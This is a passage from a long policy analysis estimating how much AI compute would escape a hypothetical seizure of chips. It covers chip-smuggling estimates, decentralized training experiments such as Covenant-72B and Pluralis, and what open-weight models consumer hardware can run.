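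Publicly alleged cases of chip diversion total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and almost 90% of that comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Another case involves a college student with six chips. About 50,000 of the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed had imported were allegedly missing, based on Nvidia's own inventory of its sites. The case suggests that a very large diversion eventually attracts attention, though possibly long after the chips are gone.

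Epoch AI estimates total smuggling from known cases by assuming what share of smuggling is detected. Its median assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured the rate for chips. Other estimates of the total are similar, including one of 452,000 H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. But the estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI's market model both draw on the same 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

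Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $15,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 210,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may come from ordinary differences in how the two countries classify goods, and servers contain other expensive parts, but the gap is about the size expected from one major smuggling route.

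Smuggled chips made up only about 3% of the world's AI compute, but that doesn't mean the other 97% was well tracked, because most buyers had no reason to send their chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 2024 to 2025, when the United States increased the incentive by restricting another popular chip. A confiscation order would at once give every owner a reason to hide chips, but it would also come with much heavier enforcement than export controls have had, so the share of compute hidden could be higher or lower than 3%.

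How easily chips can be found also depends on who is looking. Many of the chips that Washington lost track of were easy to find in China, where selling them is legal. CNAS (2025) reports 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with an implied stock of about 100,000 H100s, although it calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Chinese customs officers apparently recorded billions of dollars' worth of servers that Malaysia didn't record. Once installed, the chips need power, cooling and an internet connection, and Chinese state companies supply much of this. A consolidator in Beijing could probably find most of the chips within months, while one in Washington would know roughly how many there were but have little idea which buildings they were in.

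## Experiments in training models on scattered machines

The hardware that a seizure missed would be scattered, with a few servers in one building and a gaming card in another. To train a large model with it, the owners would have to link it over the ordinary internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this decentralized training, and distinguishes it from distributed training, in which one company links its own distant data centers. AI companies have already used distributed training for some of their largest models, but a consolidator would take those data centers first. Decentralized runs are better evidence of what could be trained on the remaining hardware, as long as they used similar hardware.

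### Why ordinary training fails over home internet

The simplest way to divide up training is to give every machine a full copy of the model. At each step, each machine processes its own share of the text and works out how every parameter should change. The machines then average these changes, called gradients, before starting the next step, so the copies stay identical. In a data center, a step can take less than a second.

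Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen if someone trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, this way over home connections. A typical home can upload about 60 megabits per second. With 32 bits for each parameter, and a factor of two for sending the gradients out and getting the average back, one exchange would take

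$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^9 \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^6 \text{ bits per second}} \approx 716{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 8 \text{ days}$$

DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest possible model would have about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

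Memory and breakdowns are obstacles too, along with bandwidth. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits each, while a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Each training step also has to wait for every machine to finish, so one unplugged computer holds up all the others. Breakdowns are common even in data centers. Meta's largest Llama 3 run, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026).

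### Fewer and smaller exchanges

DiLoCo, a training method from 2023, reduces how often the machines communicate. Each machine takes up to 500 steps on its own copy of the model before the machines average their accumulated changes. This cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500, with a small loss of quality.

The loss grows as machines are added, because more copies are drifting apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, then $n$ machines need

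$$1.5^{\log_8 n}$$

times as much compute as a single machine would to get the same result. For 10,000 machines that is about 6, and for a million it is about 15. These are extrapolations from small experiments, so the true penalty for a very large network could be quite different.

The machines can also send less in each exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a method that sorts the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each of those takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so the data shrinks by a factor of

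$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32}{64 \times (2 + 12)} \approx 146$$

Each machine saves the changes it didn't send and adds them to the next round's, so small changes that keep pointing the same way add up until the machine eventually sends them.

Covenant's machines took 30 steps between exchanges, which makes the total saving about 4,400-fold. That would reduce the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek-V3 calculation to a little over one year. The real figure would depend on the number of machines, since each machine in Covenant's system downloads the updates of all the others.

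### Splitting the model

These methods don't help a machine that is too small to hold the model. Pluralis Research, a startup, cuts the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and gives each machine one stage. Each machine runs its layers and passes the intermediate results to a machine with the next stage. The corrections then travel back along the same path.

This saves memory but adds traffic. In the 8.6-billion-parameter model that Avraham and colleagues trained, the intermediate results for one 4,096-token piece of text took up 671 megabits at each handover. Sending them would take more than three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second connection, and the run processed about 120 million such pieces. Pluralis designed the model so that the results fit into a hundredth of the space, which cut the transfer to about 0.03 seconds.

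Several machines hold copies of each stage, so if one drops out, the others can take over its work. The machines average a random 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, in the background, to keep the copies similar. Splitting a model into stages works better for larger models. Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the arithmetic, so each machine spends a smaller share of its time waiting on a slow connection.

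### Machines that only generate answers

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to spread across scattered machines. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Miahi writes in *RL Post-Training on Macs* that generating the attempts often takes more than 90% of the running time. The machines that generate them don't need to communicate with each other and can use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so only the adjustment has to happen in one place.

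The largest run of this kind was INTELLECT-2, by the startup Prime Intellect in 2025. More than 800 machines generated answers to improve QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that these machines supplied four times as much compute as the ones doing the training, but doesn't say what types they were. The model may not have improved. Kryś and colleagues cite a later comparison in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though the cause may have been a general problem with reinforcement learning methods at the time.

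In 2026, Miahi used hardware that people have at home to help train a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Fourteen Macs in four countries generated the model's answers, while a single B200 data center chip did the training. The model's score on a set of biomedical questions rose from 29% to 63%. The B200 sent out a new version of the model about every ten minutes. Most parameters hadn't changed enough to matter at the Macs' lower precision, so each update was about 90 megabytes instead of 9 gigabytes and would take about seven seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. One of the Macs was Miahi's own laptop, which he kept using during the run.

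This is the clearest case of consumer machines doing most of the work in improving a model. But the group started from a model that a company had already trained, and 14 Macs were enough to keep the B200 fully occupied, so a bigger group would have needed more data center chips. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil calls training a frontier model across ordinary computers almost impossible, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. He says reinforcement learning might change that, but considers this highly uncertain.

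### Whose chips they were

The runs below trained models from scratch. Where the developers didn't publish the compute, the figure is the usual approximation of six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s |
| Node0 (2025) | 7.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1,700 consumer-grade cards over the whole run |
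| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 135 B200s at a time |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 contributors' machines at a time, and 44 of Pluralis's own |
| Pluralis-13B (2026) | 13 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | A mix of home, cloud and marketplace machines |

INTELLECT-1, also from Prime Intellect, was trained on data center chips in groups of eight. Each group trained independently for about 38 minutes, then spent seven or eight minutes synchronizing with the others. Epoch AI rates the model about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute, so scattering the chips doesn't seem to have made it much worse.

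Covenant-72B is the largest run by compute and has the best results. Each participant was expected to contribute at least eight B200s. An average of 17 took part at a time, and at least 70 did over the whole run. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and lost about 70 seconds to each exchange. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, the model correctly answered 67.1% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B therefore roughly matched a data center model from 2023, nearly three years earlier. It also did much better than Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that the startup Nous Research trained over the internet. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four options.

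Anyone could join Covenant's run without permission, but few people could afford to. Cruz, who works on a rival system, estimates in *Orion-100B* that taking part cost each participant about $50 an hour. Each participant's eight B200s were equivalent to 20 H100s, so every participant would have exceeded the 16-chip threshold in the MIRI draft treaty.

Cruz's own run used single A100s, an older data center chip, in five American data centers. It reached about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place. It stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost, so it demonstrated the method without producing a useful model. At its speed of about 9,000 tokens per second, a trillion tokens would take three and a half years. Consumer machines are the last item on Cruz's list of future steps. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes another model that the company refined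 over the internet, also on machines in data centers.

These runs are relevant to the middle tier, where a consolidator might miss a few servers in each of many buildings. The MIRI paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that frontier-scale training across many smaller sites could be feasible. The losses in the runs above suggest that it would cost more than training in one data center. The runs are much weaker evidence about training on hardware in homes.

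### Pluralis's volunteers

Only Pluralis has trained models from scratch with large numbers of consumer cards. In its first public run, Node0, 303 people used about 1,700 cards over a little more than three weeks, according to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. Many had connections slower than 100 megabits per second, so this run was probably the closest to what homes could do after a seizure. Machines constantly dropped out, and some managed to average their results with only 10% of the others holding the same layers. The run still kept pace with a comparison run in a data center. But it involved so little computing that sixteen H100s, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, could have done the same amount in a little over a day.

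Pluralis-8B, which ran for 40 days in May and June 2026, used about 19 times as much compute. It reached 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster, and its training error stayed close to that of a centralized run. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping training.

Avraham and colleagues describe the contributors' hardware as mostly consumer cards, but the cards weren't necessarily in people's homes. Each machine needed 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a 200-megabit connection and a card with at least 24 gigabytes of its own memory, requirements that rule out most gaming PCs. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which is typical of servers. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says that its runs combine home cards with cloud machines and machines rented on online marketplaces. By late June, only about 40% of the contributors' machines had one of the two gaming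 models, the RTX 4090 or 5090. Most of the others had professional workstation cards or the L40S, a data center card.

Pluralis also supplied much of the compute itself. The run processed 170,000 tokens per second at 4.2 tokens per trillion operations, so the pooled hardware had a peak speed of

$$\frac{170{,}000}{4.2} \approx 40{,}500 \text{ trillion operations per second}$$

That is the speed of about 41 H100s. On May 19, before most contributors had joined, the run's public dashboard showed that Pluralis was providing 92% of the run's 28,420 trillion operations per second, or about 26,100 trillion. If Pluralis's machines stayed at that level, the contributors later supplied a little over a third of the total, averaging about 240 trillion operations per second each. Pluralis's machines were faster on average than both the contributors' machines and an RTX 5090, so they were probably data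 center chips. The first and last stages of the model ran only on Pluralis's machines.

Without the company's own chips, the Pluralis-8B run would have needed about 170 contributors' machines at a time. That seems achievable, but the run would have had the compute of a few dozen H100s. The Pluralis-13B run, in September 2026, tested a new version of the system and was even smaller.

### How far behind the frontier

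By the end of 2025, the largest decentralized runs had used roughly a thousandth of the compute that went into the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI found that they had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or around 20-fold a year, while frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and closing it would take

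$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000}{\ln (20/5)} \approx 5 \text{ years}$$

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years, which would be the middle of 2031.

The runs of 2026 don't support the faster rate. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did about 16 months earlier, or growth of roughly fivefold a year. That is no faster than the frontier's growth, and every later run in the table was smaller. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but so far the gap doesn't seem to be closing. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP as a hundred times larger than Grok 4's. This puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

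Epoch AI doesn't think bandwidth will be the limiting factor for decentralized training. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple methods to reduce communication, exchanging updates every 100 steps and sending them in 8 bits. Sending only a quarter of the values, in 4 bits each, could let the same connections support a model eight times larger. Training it would take about 64 times as much compute, because larger models also need proportionally more text. Nobody has tested all the known methods together at that size, and some combinations may fail, but Covenant-72B suggests at least part of this increase is achievable.

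Epoch AI doubts that decentralized developers can gather enough chips. At the end of 2025, its largest active example, Covenant's network, had about 1/300 of the effective speed of the largest data centers.

### Folding@home and Bitcoin

Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to estimate how large such a pool could become. One is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates the movements of proteins. At its peak in 2020, it had about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million ordinary processors and performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4.

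This overstates how much training the same hardware could do. Folding@home's machines worked on separate tasks, and Kryś and colleagues warn against translating the project's speed directly into AI training. Pluralis's run used about 20% of its hardware's peak speed, according to its dashboard. Folding@home's combined peak speed was equal to that of about 2,400 H100s. At 20% of that speed, its machines would have performed about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's training took.

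Today's cards are much faster, though. At the speed and efficiency of the contributors' machines in Pluralis-8B, about 1.2 million cards could do in 100 days as much computing as Grok 4's training took. That is four times as many graphics cards as Folding@home had, and under 1% of the world's gaming cards and consoles. The true requirement would be several times higher, because efficiency falls as machines are added and few home cards are as fast as those in Pluralis's run, but enough hardware probably exists.

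Willing owners are much scarcer. Pluralis received 3.3 million requests to join, but they came from only 612 internet addresses, many of which sent thousands of automatic requests. It capped the run at about 60 contributors, so the run doesn't show how many would have joined without the cap. Still, hundreds of addresses are far fewer than a million cards. Folding@home's peak also came during the first months of the pandemic, when many people wanted to help with research on the virus. Fear of losing access to AI might attract a similar number, but a government that punished participation would deter many of them.

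Bitcoin has attracted far more hardware because it pays miners. Epoch AI values the machines and buildings behind it at about $30 billion, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt AI data center that could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger than they were in 2025, with Folding@home as the low case and Bitcoin as the high one.

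The high case depends on money and on industrial sites like those where Chinese miners kept working after the 2021 ban. A consolidator could find many of these sites. A training network as large as Bitcoin would therefore consist mostly of hardware that belongs in the two larger tiers, and a successful seizure would take much of it.

### Would access to new models be guaranteed?

Pluralis's founder, Alexander Long, is much more optimistic. Long (2024) argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that an open network could assemble far more compute than any company and would therefore train the best models. He writes that if decentralized training works, "base model access is guaranteed". A base model is the product of the main stage of training, before developers refine it into a chatbot or an agent.

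The need he identifies is real. Pluralis points out that most open-weight models exist because a company paid to train them and then gave them away. A consolidator would probably end those releases. People could keep the models they had already saved and improve them with reinforcement learning, but they would need another way to train new base models.

Long's evidence on scale is out of date. He notes that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, which he considered a hundred times more than the largest centrally controlled pools of compute. By late 2026, the AI data centers in Epoch AI's survey had almost as much power combined, and they hold less than half of the world's AI compute. Long also accepts that volunteer computing never came close to matching the largest companies. In his comparison, one year of Meta's planned chip purchases was about a hundred times larger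 than Folding@home at its peak.

Epoch AI thinks that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, and the runs of 2026 fit that forecast better than they fit Long's. But it expects the smaller models that such networks can train to follow not too far behind the frontier as chips and methods improve, and it warns that rules enforced through large data centers would not reach them. So the networks may guarantee access to some new base models, though probably not to models that compete with those of a consolidator with tens of millions of H100-equivalents.

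In Pluralis's design, no participant holds all of a model's parameters, and the company is working on ways to make it impossible to extract them. This is meant to let contributors share in the income from a model they trained together. But it also means the model could be lost if a seizure took every machine that holds a particular piece, whereas an open-weight model survives as long as one person has a copy.

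### Networks that nobody tried to stop

All these networks operated in the open. Pluralis showed the number and locations of its machines on a public website. Covenant's participants registered on a public blockchain. They exchanged their updates through Cloudflare, a large American internet company, as did Miahi's Macs. To end either of these two runs, a government could have started with an order to Cloudflare.

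Pluralis' *Overview* sets the goal that training should slow down, not stop, if a government suddenly cuts off access to cloud chips. Pluralis-8B would have had trouble meeting this goal because, without the company's machines, the model would have had no first or last stage until someone replaced those machines. Pluralis also ran the single service that decided who could join and renewed their credentials. For Pluralis-13B, the company removed one of these dependencies by letting machines pass work directly to each other instead of through central ones.

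The steady turnover of contributors is only mild evidence that a network could survive a crackdown, because volunteers left a few at a time and others were waiting to replace them. Raids could remove many machines at once and discourage others from joining. When one stage of Pluralis-8B lost a lot of its compute, the whole run slowed, because every stage has to wait for the slowest.

Hostile participants are another danger, since a state could join an open network and send it false results. Lidin and colleagues describe a scoring system that tests whether each participant's updates improve the model and rejects those that don't. Pluralis checks that newcomers are running unmodified software, but hasn't yet built defenses against participants who try to disrupt training. When Cruz and his colleagues opened their system to the public in June 2025, it collapsed almost immediately under overload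 and attacks, and they spent most of the following year on much smaller models.

Kryś and colleagues worry about a training network that has no central point of control and that no government could switch off. As of mid-2025, they knew of no training system that fully fit this description.

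## What a single consumer machine can run

A saved open-weight model can run without a network, so the slow home internet that holds back pooled training doesn't limit it. The limits are whether the machine has enough memory to hold the model and how fast the processor can read the model from that memory.

### Fitting the model into memory

A model's parameters take up

$$\text{size} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

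A 32-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter needs 64 gigabytes of memory, twice what an RTX 5090 has. Home users therefore quantize the model, which means rounding its parameters to fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model needs 16 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte card.

Rounding seems to reduce a model's quality only slightly. A user of Nvidia's developer forum compressed Qwen3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to about 4 bits per weight. According to the post, *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, the model's score on the MMLU exam fell from 83.5% to 82.9%. But this is only one multiple-choice test, and small errors could add up more in long tasks.

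The card also needs room for the key-value cache and about 2 gigabytes for other software. Epoch AI assumed in August 2025 that a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs a cache of about 7 gigabytes. With that cache, a 24-gigabyte card can hold a model with up to 27 billion parameters, and a 32-gigabyte card up to 40 billion. Newer models need much smaller caches. The forum user's computer, a DGX Spark with 128 gigabytes of memory, had room for a cache of 2.56 million tokens, so each token took less than 50 kilobytes and 8,000 tokens would take less than 0.4 gigabytes. Epoch AI's size limits are therefore a little too low now.

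### Reading the model fast enough

Because the processor reads the parameters again for every token it generates, memory speed sets a ceiling:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory speed}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. The whole model still has to fit in memory, but the processor reads much less of it. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models and hardware.

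The table below applies the formula to typical devices, with all models at 4 bits.

| Machine | Memory speed (GB per second) | Model | Size | Read per token | Ceiling (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 70 | 4 billion parameters | 2 GB | 2 GB | 35 |
| Common 8 GB gaming card | 270 | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 4.5 GB | 60 |
| 24 GB gaming card | 1,000 | 32 billion | 16 GB | 16 GB | 62 |
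| 24 GB gaming card | 1,000 | 35 billion, 3 billion active | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 667 |
| Desktop with 256 GB | 800 | 284 billion, 13 billion active | 142 GB | 6.5 GB | 123 |

If the desktop had to read all 284 billion parameters for each token, it would produce fewer than six tokens a second.

In tests by the software company Quesma, a MacBook with 128 gigabytes of memory ran a 27-billion-parameter model at 8 bits and produced 18 tokens a second. That speed requires reading about 490 gigabytes per second from memory, 80% of the roughly 614 that Apple advertises. A 35-billion-parameter model with 3 billion active reached 93 tokens a second, less than half the speed that memory bandwidth would allow, probably because other work takes a larger share of the time when there is less to read. The laptop also ran a heavily compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash at 33 tokens a second, using 103 gigabytes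 of memory.

Software can raise generation speed above the limit given by the simple formula. With multi-token prediction, a process that uses less compute predicts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them in one pass through its weights. On Quesma's laptop, this raised the 27-billion-parameter model's speed from 18 to 32 tokens a second, above the formula's limit of 23.

### The best models for one card

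In early December 2026, the top open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters were Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines. Both scored 300 on a general ability index in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, one point ahead of Nanbeige4.3-33B. All three fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card when their weights are stored at 4 bits each. The top two are also fast for their size because they use only 3 billion and 5.4 billion parameters per token, respectively.

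An 8-gigabyte card could also run a model about as capable as one that had needed a far more expensive card eight months earlier. K2 Horizon 7B, which needs about 4 gigabytes, scored 256 on the same index. Google's Gemma 4 31B, one of the two leading models under 32 billion parameters in April, scored 253.

Epoch AI measured how far such models trail the frontier by comparing the best scores of models that fit on one gaming card with the best scores of all models. It fitted a straight line to each set of scores by release date and calculated the average distance between the lines in months. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, it was 6.3 months. The longest lag was 12.4 months, on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.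 Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

That estimate dates from August 2025, but later results suggest a lag in the same range or slightly above it:

- Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) found in April that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5, a model from eight months earlier. But this was GPT-5 at medium effort, which was not its strongest setting.
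- A 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026 scores 144 on Epoch AI's own index of ability, according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*. The frontier passed that score between December 2024 and March 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, which gives a lag of 11 to 14 months. Epoch AI has since revised the index, so this is approximate, and the model wasn't the strongest of its size.
- The programmer Willison (2026) tried Qwen3.8 27B at home in August for *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*. He judged that a year earlier it would have competed with the best proprietary models.

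A lag of about a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2026.

The best open-weight models of any size trail the frontier by much less, an average of four months according to Epoch AI in May 2026, but they don't fit on consumer machines. The largest Qwen 3.8 model has 2.4 trillion parameters and needs 1,200 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unregistered, have 1,280 gigabytes. Someone who kept two servers from the middle tier could run models perhaps eight months more advanced than those that fit on a gaming card.

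### Why data centers serve so many users per chip

A chip that generates text for one person is mostly idle. It performs one or two operations for each byte it reads, though its design allows for two or three hundred, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm. A data center uses the spare capacity by batching, or generating text for many users at once. The chip reads the parameters from memory once and applies them to every user's next token, but it keeps a separate cache for each user.

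If $B$ is the memory speed, $W$ the size of the model and $c$ the size of each user's cache, then $N$ users together get at most

$$\frac{N B}{W + N c} \text{ tokens per second}$$

An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second. With the 16-gigabyte model and half a gigabyte of cache per user, enough for about 10,000 tokens, the formula gives these results:

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each | Total tokens per second |
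|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | 203 |
| 10 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 73 | 4,400 |
| 120 | 44 | 5,300 |

With 120 users, the H100 produces 26 times as much text as with one, and each user still gets text faster than most people read. Memory then runs out, because the model and the caches take up 76 of the chip's 80 gigabytes.

Published measurements show the same pattern. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a run in which one user of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model, got 216 tokens a second. In another run, 64 users got 40 tokens a second each, a total 12 times higher, even though that run used a slightly older type of chip.

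Data centers also gain from fast links between chips, which homes don't have. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding-agent sessions to measure how many agents a system can serve at a set speed. NVIDIA reports that its racks of 72 linked chips serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. This figure is NVIDIA's best case for its own product, at the highest speed tested.

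Gaming cards can also process requests in batches. After loading the 16-gigabyte model, a 24-gigabyte card has about 6 gigabytes left for caches, enough to serve 12 users at once at 45 tokens a second each. Few households have 12 simultaneous users, but one person could give 12 agents different tasks.

### Counting the copies

The number of copies the world's hardware could run depends on what counts as a copy. Here, a copy means one user's conversation or one agent's task. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) similarly counts AI systems by the roles they fill for users, so one group of chips running a hundred conversations counts as a hundred systems.

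By the earlier estimate, gaming hardware with enough memory to be useful comes to 3.8 million H100-equivalents. If the average card in this group performs 45 trillion operations per second, that is about 85 million cards. Perhaps 5 million of them, or one in 50 of all gaming cards and consoles, have at least 24 gigabytes of memory, but this is a guess and could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

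| Hardware | Model | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million smaller gaming cards, one user each | 9 billion parameters | 80 million |
| 5 million large gaming cards, one user each | 32 billion | 5 million |
| The same 5 million cards, 12 users each | 32 billion | 60 million |
| Google's Omaha site (199,000 H100-equivalents) | 32 billion | 24 million |
| All running data centers (about 37 million) | 32 billion | 4.4 billion |

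The Omaha site alone could run almost five times as many copies of the larger model as all the large gaming cards combined, if each card served one user. Those cards would provide about 0.1% of the world's copies, or a little over 1% with batching. Both shares are below the 2% to 7% of useful compute that consumer devices contribute, partly because most of those devices can't hold the larger model. In practice, data centers would run fewer copies because they would use much of their capacity for bigger models.

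Phones could add perhaps a billion copies of a 4-billion-parameter model if a fifth of them have enough memory, but only until they overheat or their batteries run down. The models that fit on phones are also further behind the most capable models. The investor Tunguz uses an old test of short programming problems to compare a phone-sized version of Gemma 4 with GPT-4o, which came out 23 months earlier.

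If owners surrendered large gaming cards at the rate the Dutch surrendered their radios, they would still have 1.5 million cards. With one person using each, the cards could run 1.5 million copies of a model about a year behind the frontier.

### Renting out idle gaming cards

Some companies already sell time on other people's gaming graphics cards. Salad pays owners to run customers' jobs while their PCs are idle, and Vast.ai runs a marketplace where people and companies rent out cards by the hour. Home cards are best suited to work that splits into small, separate pieces, such as generating images or transcribing recordings.

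The number of machines registered with such a network is poor evidence of its size, because a registered card may rarely be available or may not exist. In April 2024, attackers registered large numbers of fake graphics cards with io.net, a network that pays owners in cryptocurrency. Some of the real machines are probably not in homes, since Pluralis's training runs included server-like machines.

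Home cards are also unreliable, because owners want them back. If interruptions come at random, and on average once every $H$ hours, the chance of finishing a job of $T$ hours without one is

$$e^{-T/H}$$

With an interruption every eight hours on average, a ten-minute job would finish 98% of the time and an eight-hour job only 37% of the time. Customers can save their progress and continue on another card, but then they have to move the data and load the model again.

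These rental networks would do little to keep compute from a consolidator. A rental company needs each machine's internet address to send it work and some way to pay its owner, so its records would give a consolidator a list of people with good gaming cards.

### What the scores leave out

Benchmark scores don't show how long an answer takes at home. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model, running in a data center at 64 tokens a second, took 28.8 minutes per task on a recent version of the Intelligence Index. That is about 110,000 tokens per task. At the 20 tokens a second that Willison typically got at home, the same task would take an hour and a half.

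Much of this text is reasoning that the user never needs to read. When Willison asked the model for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, it took 21 minutes and wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning before the 3,223 tokens of the drawing. With reasoning turned off, it took just over two minutes, but the drawing was worse. A small program he requested for labeling photographs was also worse without reasoning, because it put the labels in the wrong places.

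Users report mixed results on longer tasks. Willison connected the model to a coding agent, which correctly explained part of a large program, then wrote and tested a working file converter. Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models at home, says he uses an earlier 27-billion-parameter model almost daily, but for "small mundane tasks" (quoted in Willison 2026). The programming site Pedal Assist Coding found that Qwen 3.8 on a Mac Studio took 15 to 20 times as long as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for some work. Mixture-of-experts models should narrow that gap.

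Long tasks also use more memory. In the recorded coding sessions that Artificial Analysis replays, an agent takes up to 200 turns, and its context averages 27,000 tokens and can reach 131,000. At 50 kilobytes per token, the longest context would need 6.6 gigabytes of cache. Together with Willison's 17-gigabyte model file, that would almost fill a 24-gigabyte card.

Small models are weakest at recalling facts. On a test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B a score of −42 and GPT-5 at medium effort −10, although the two tied on its overall index. It found that more reasoning can't close this gap, because a small model has less room to store knowledge. A user can partly compensate by letting the model search the internet, but this helps less if the consolidator restricts access.

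Power is a smaller problem. A gaming PC that draws 0.5 kilowatts and produces 60 tokens a second uses about 2.3 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. That electricity costs about 40 cents at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical American price, while cloud companies charge about $3 for a million output tokens from Qwen3.8 27B. An H100 serving 120 users would need only about 0.07 kilowatt-hours, including cooling, to produce the same number of tokens. That thirtyfold difference matters to someone running a large service on home cards, but hardly at all to one person running a model for their own use.

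Home users depend far more on companies that publish models. The 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026 was about a year behind the frontier when it came out. By December, the best score on Epoch AI's index was 173, which was 29 points above the model's score. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the model was then about two years behind. If a consolidator ended new releases, every saved model would fall behind in the same way unless people improved it themselves.

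Existing software would keep working on existing machines, and Willison's model file is small enough to copy onto a cheap memory stick. But the software is still improving quickly. Within two days of Qwen3.8 27B's release, volunteers had found settings that made the model run about 72% faster on Willison's DGX Spark. They shared these settings on public websites, which a consolidator could close.

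## Whether a small remainder of compute would count: the arguments

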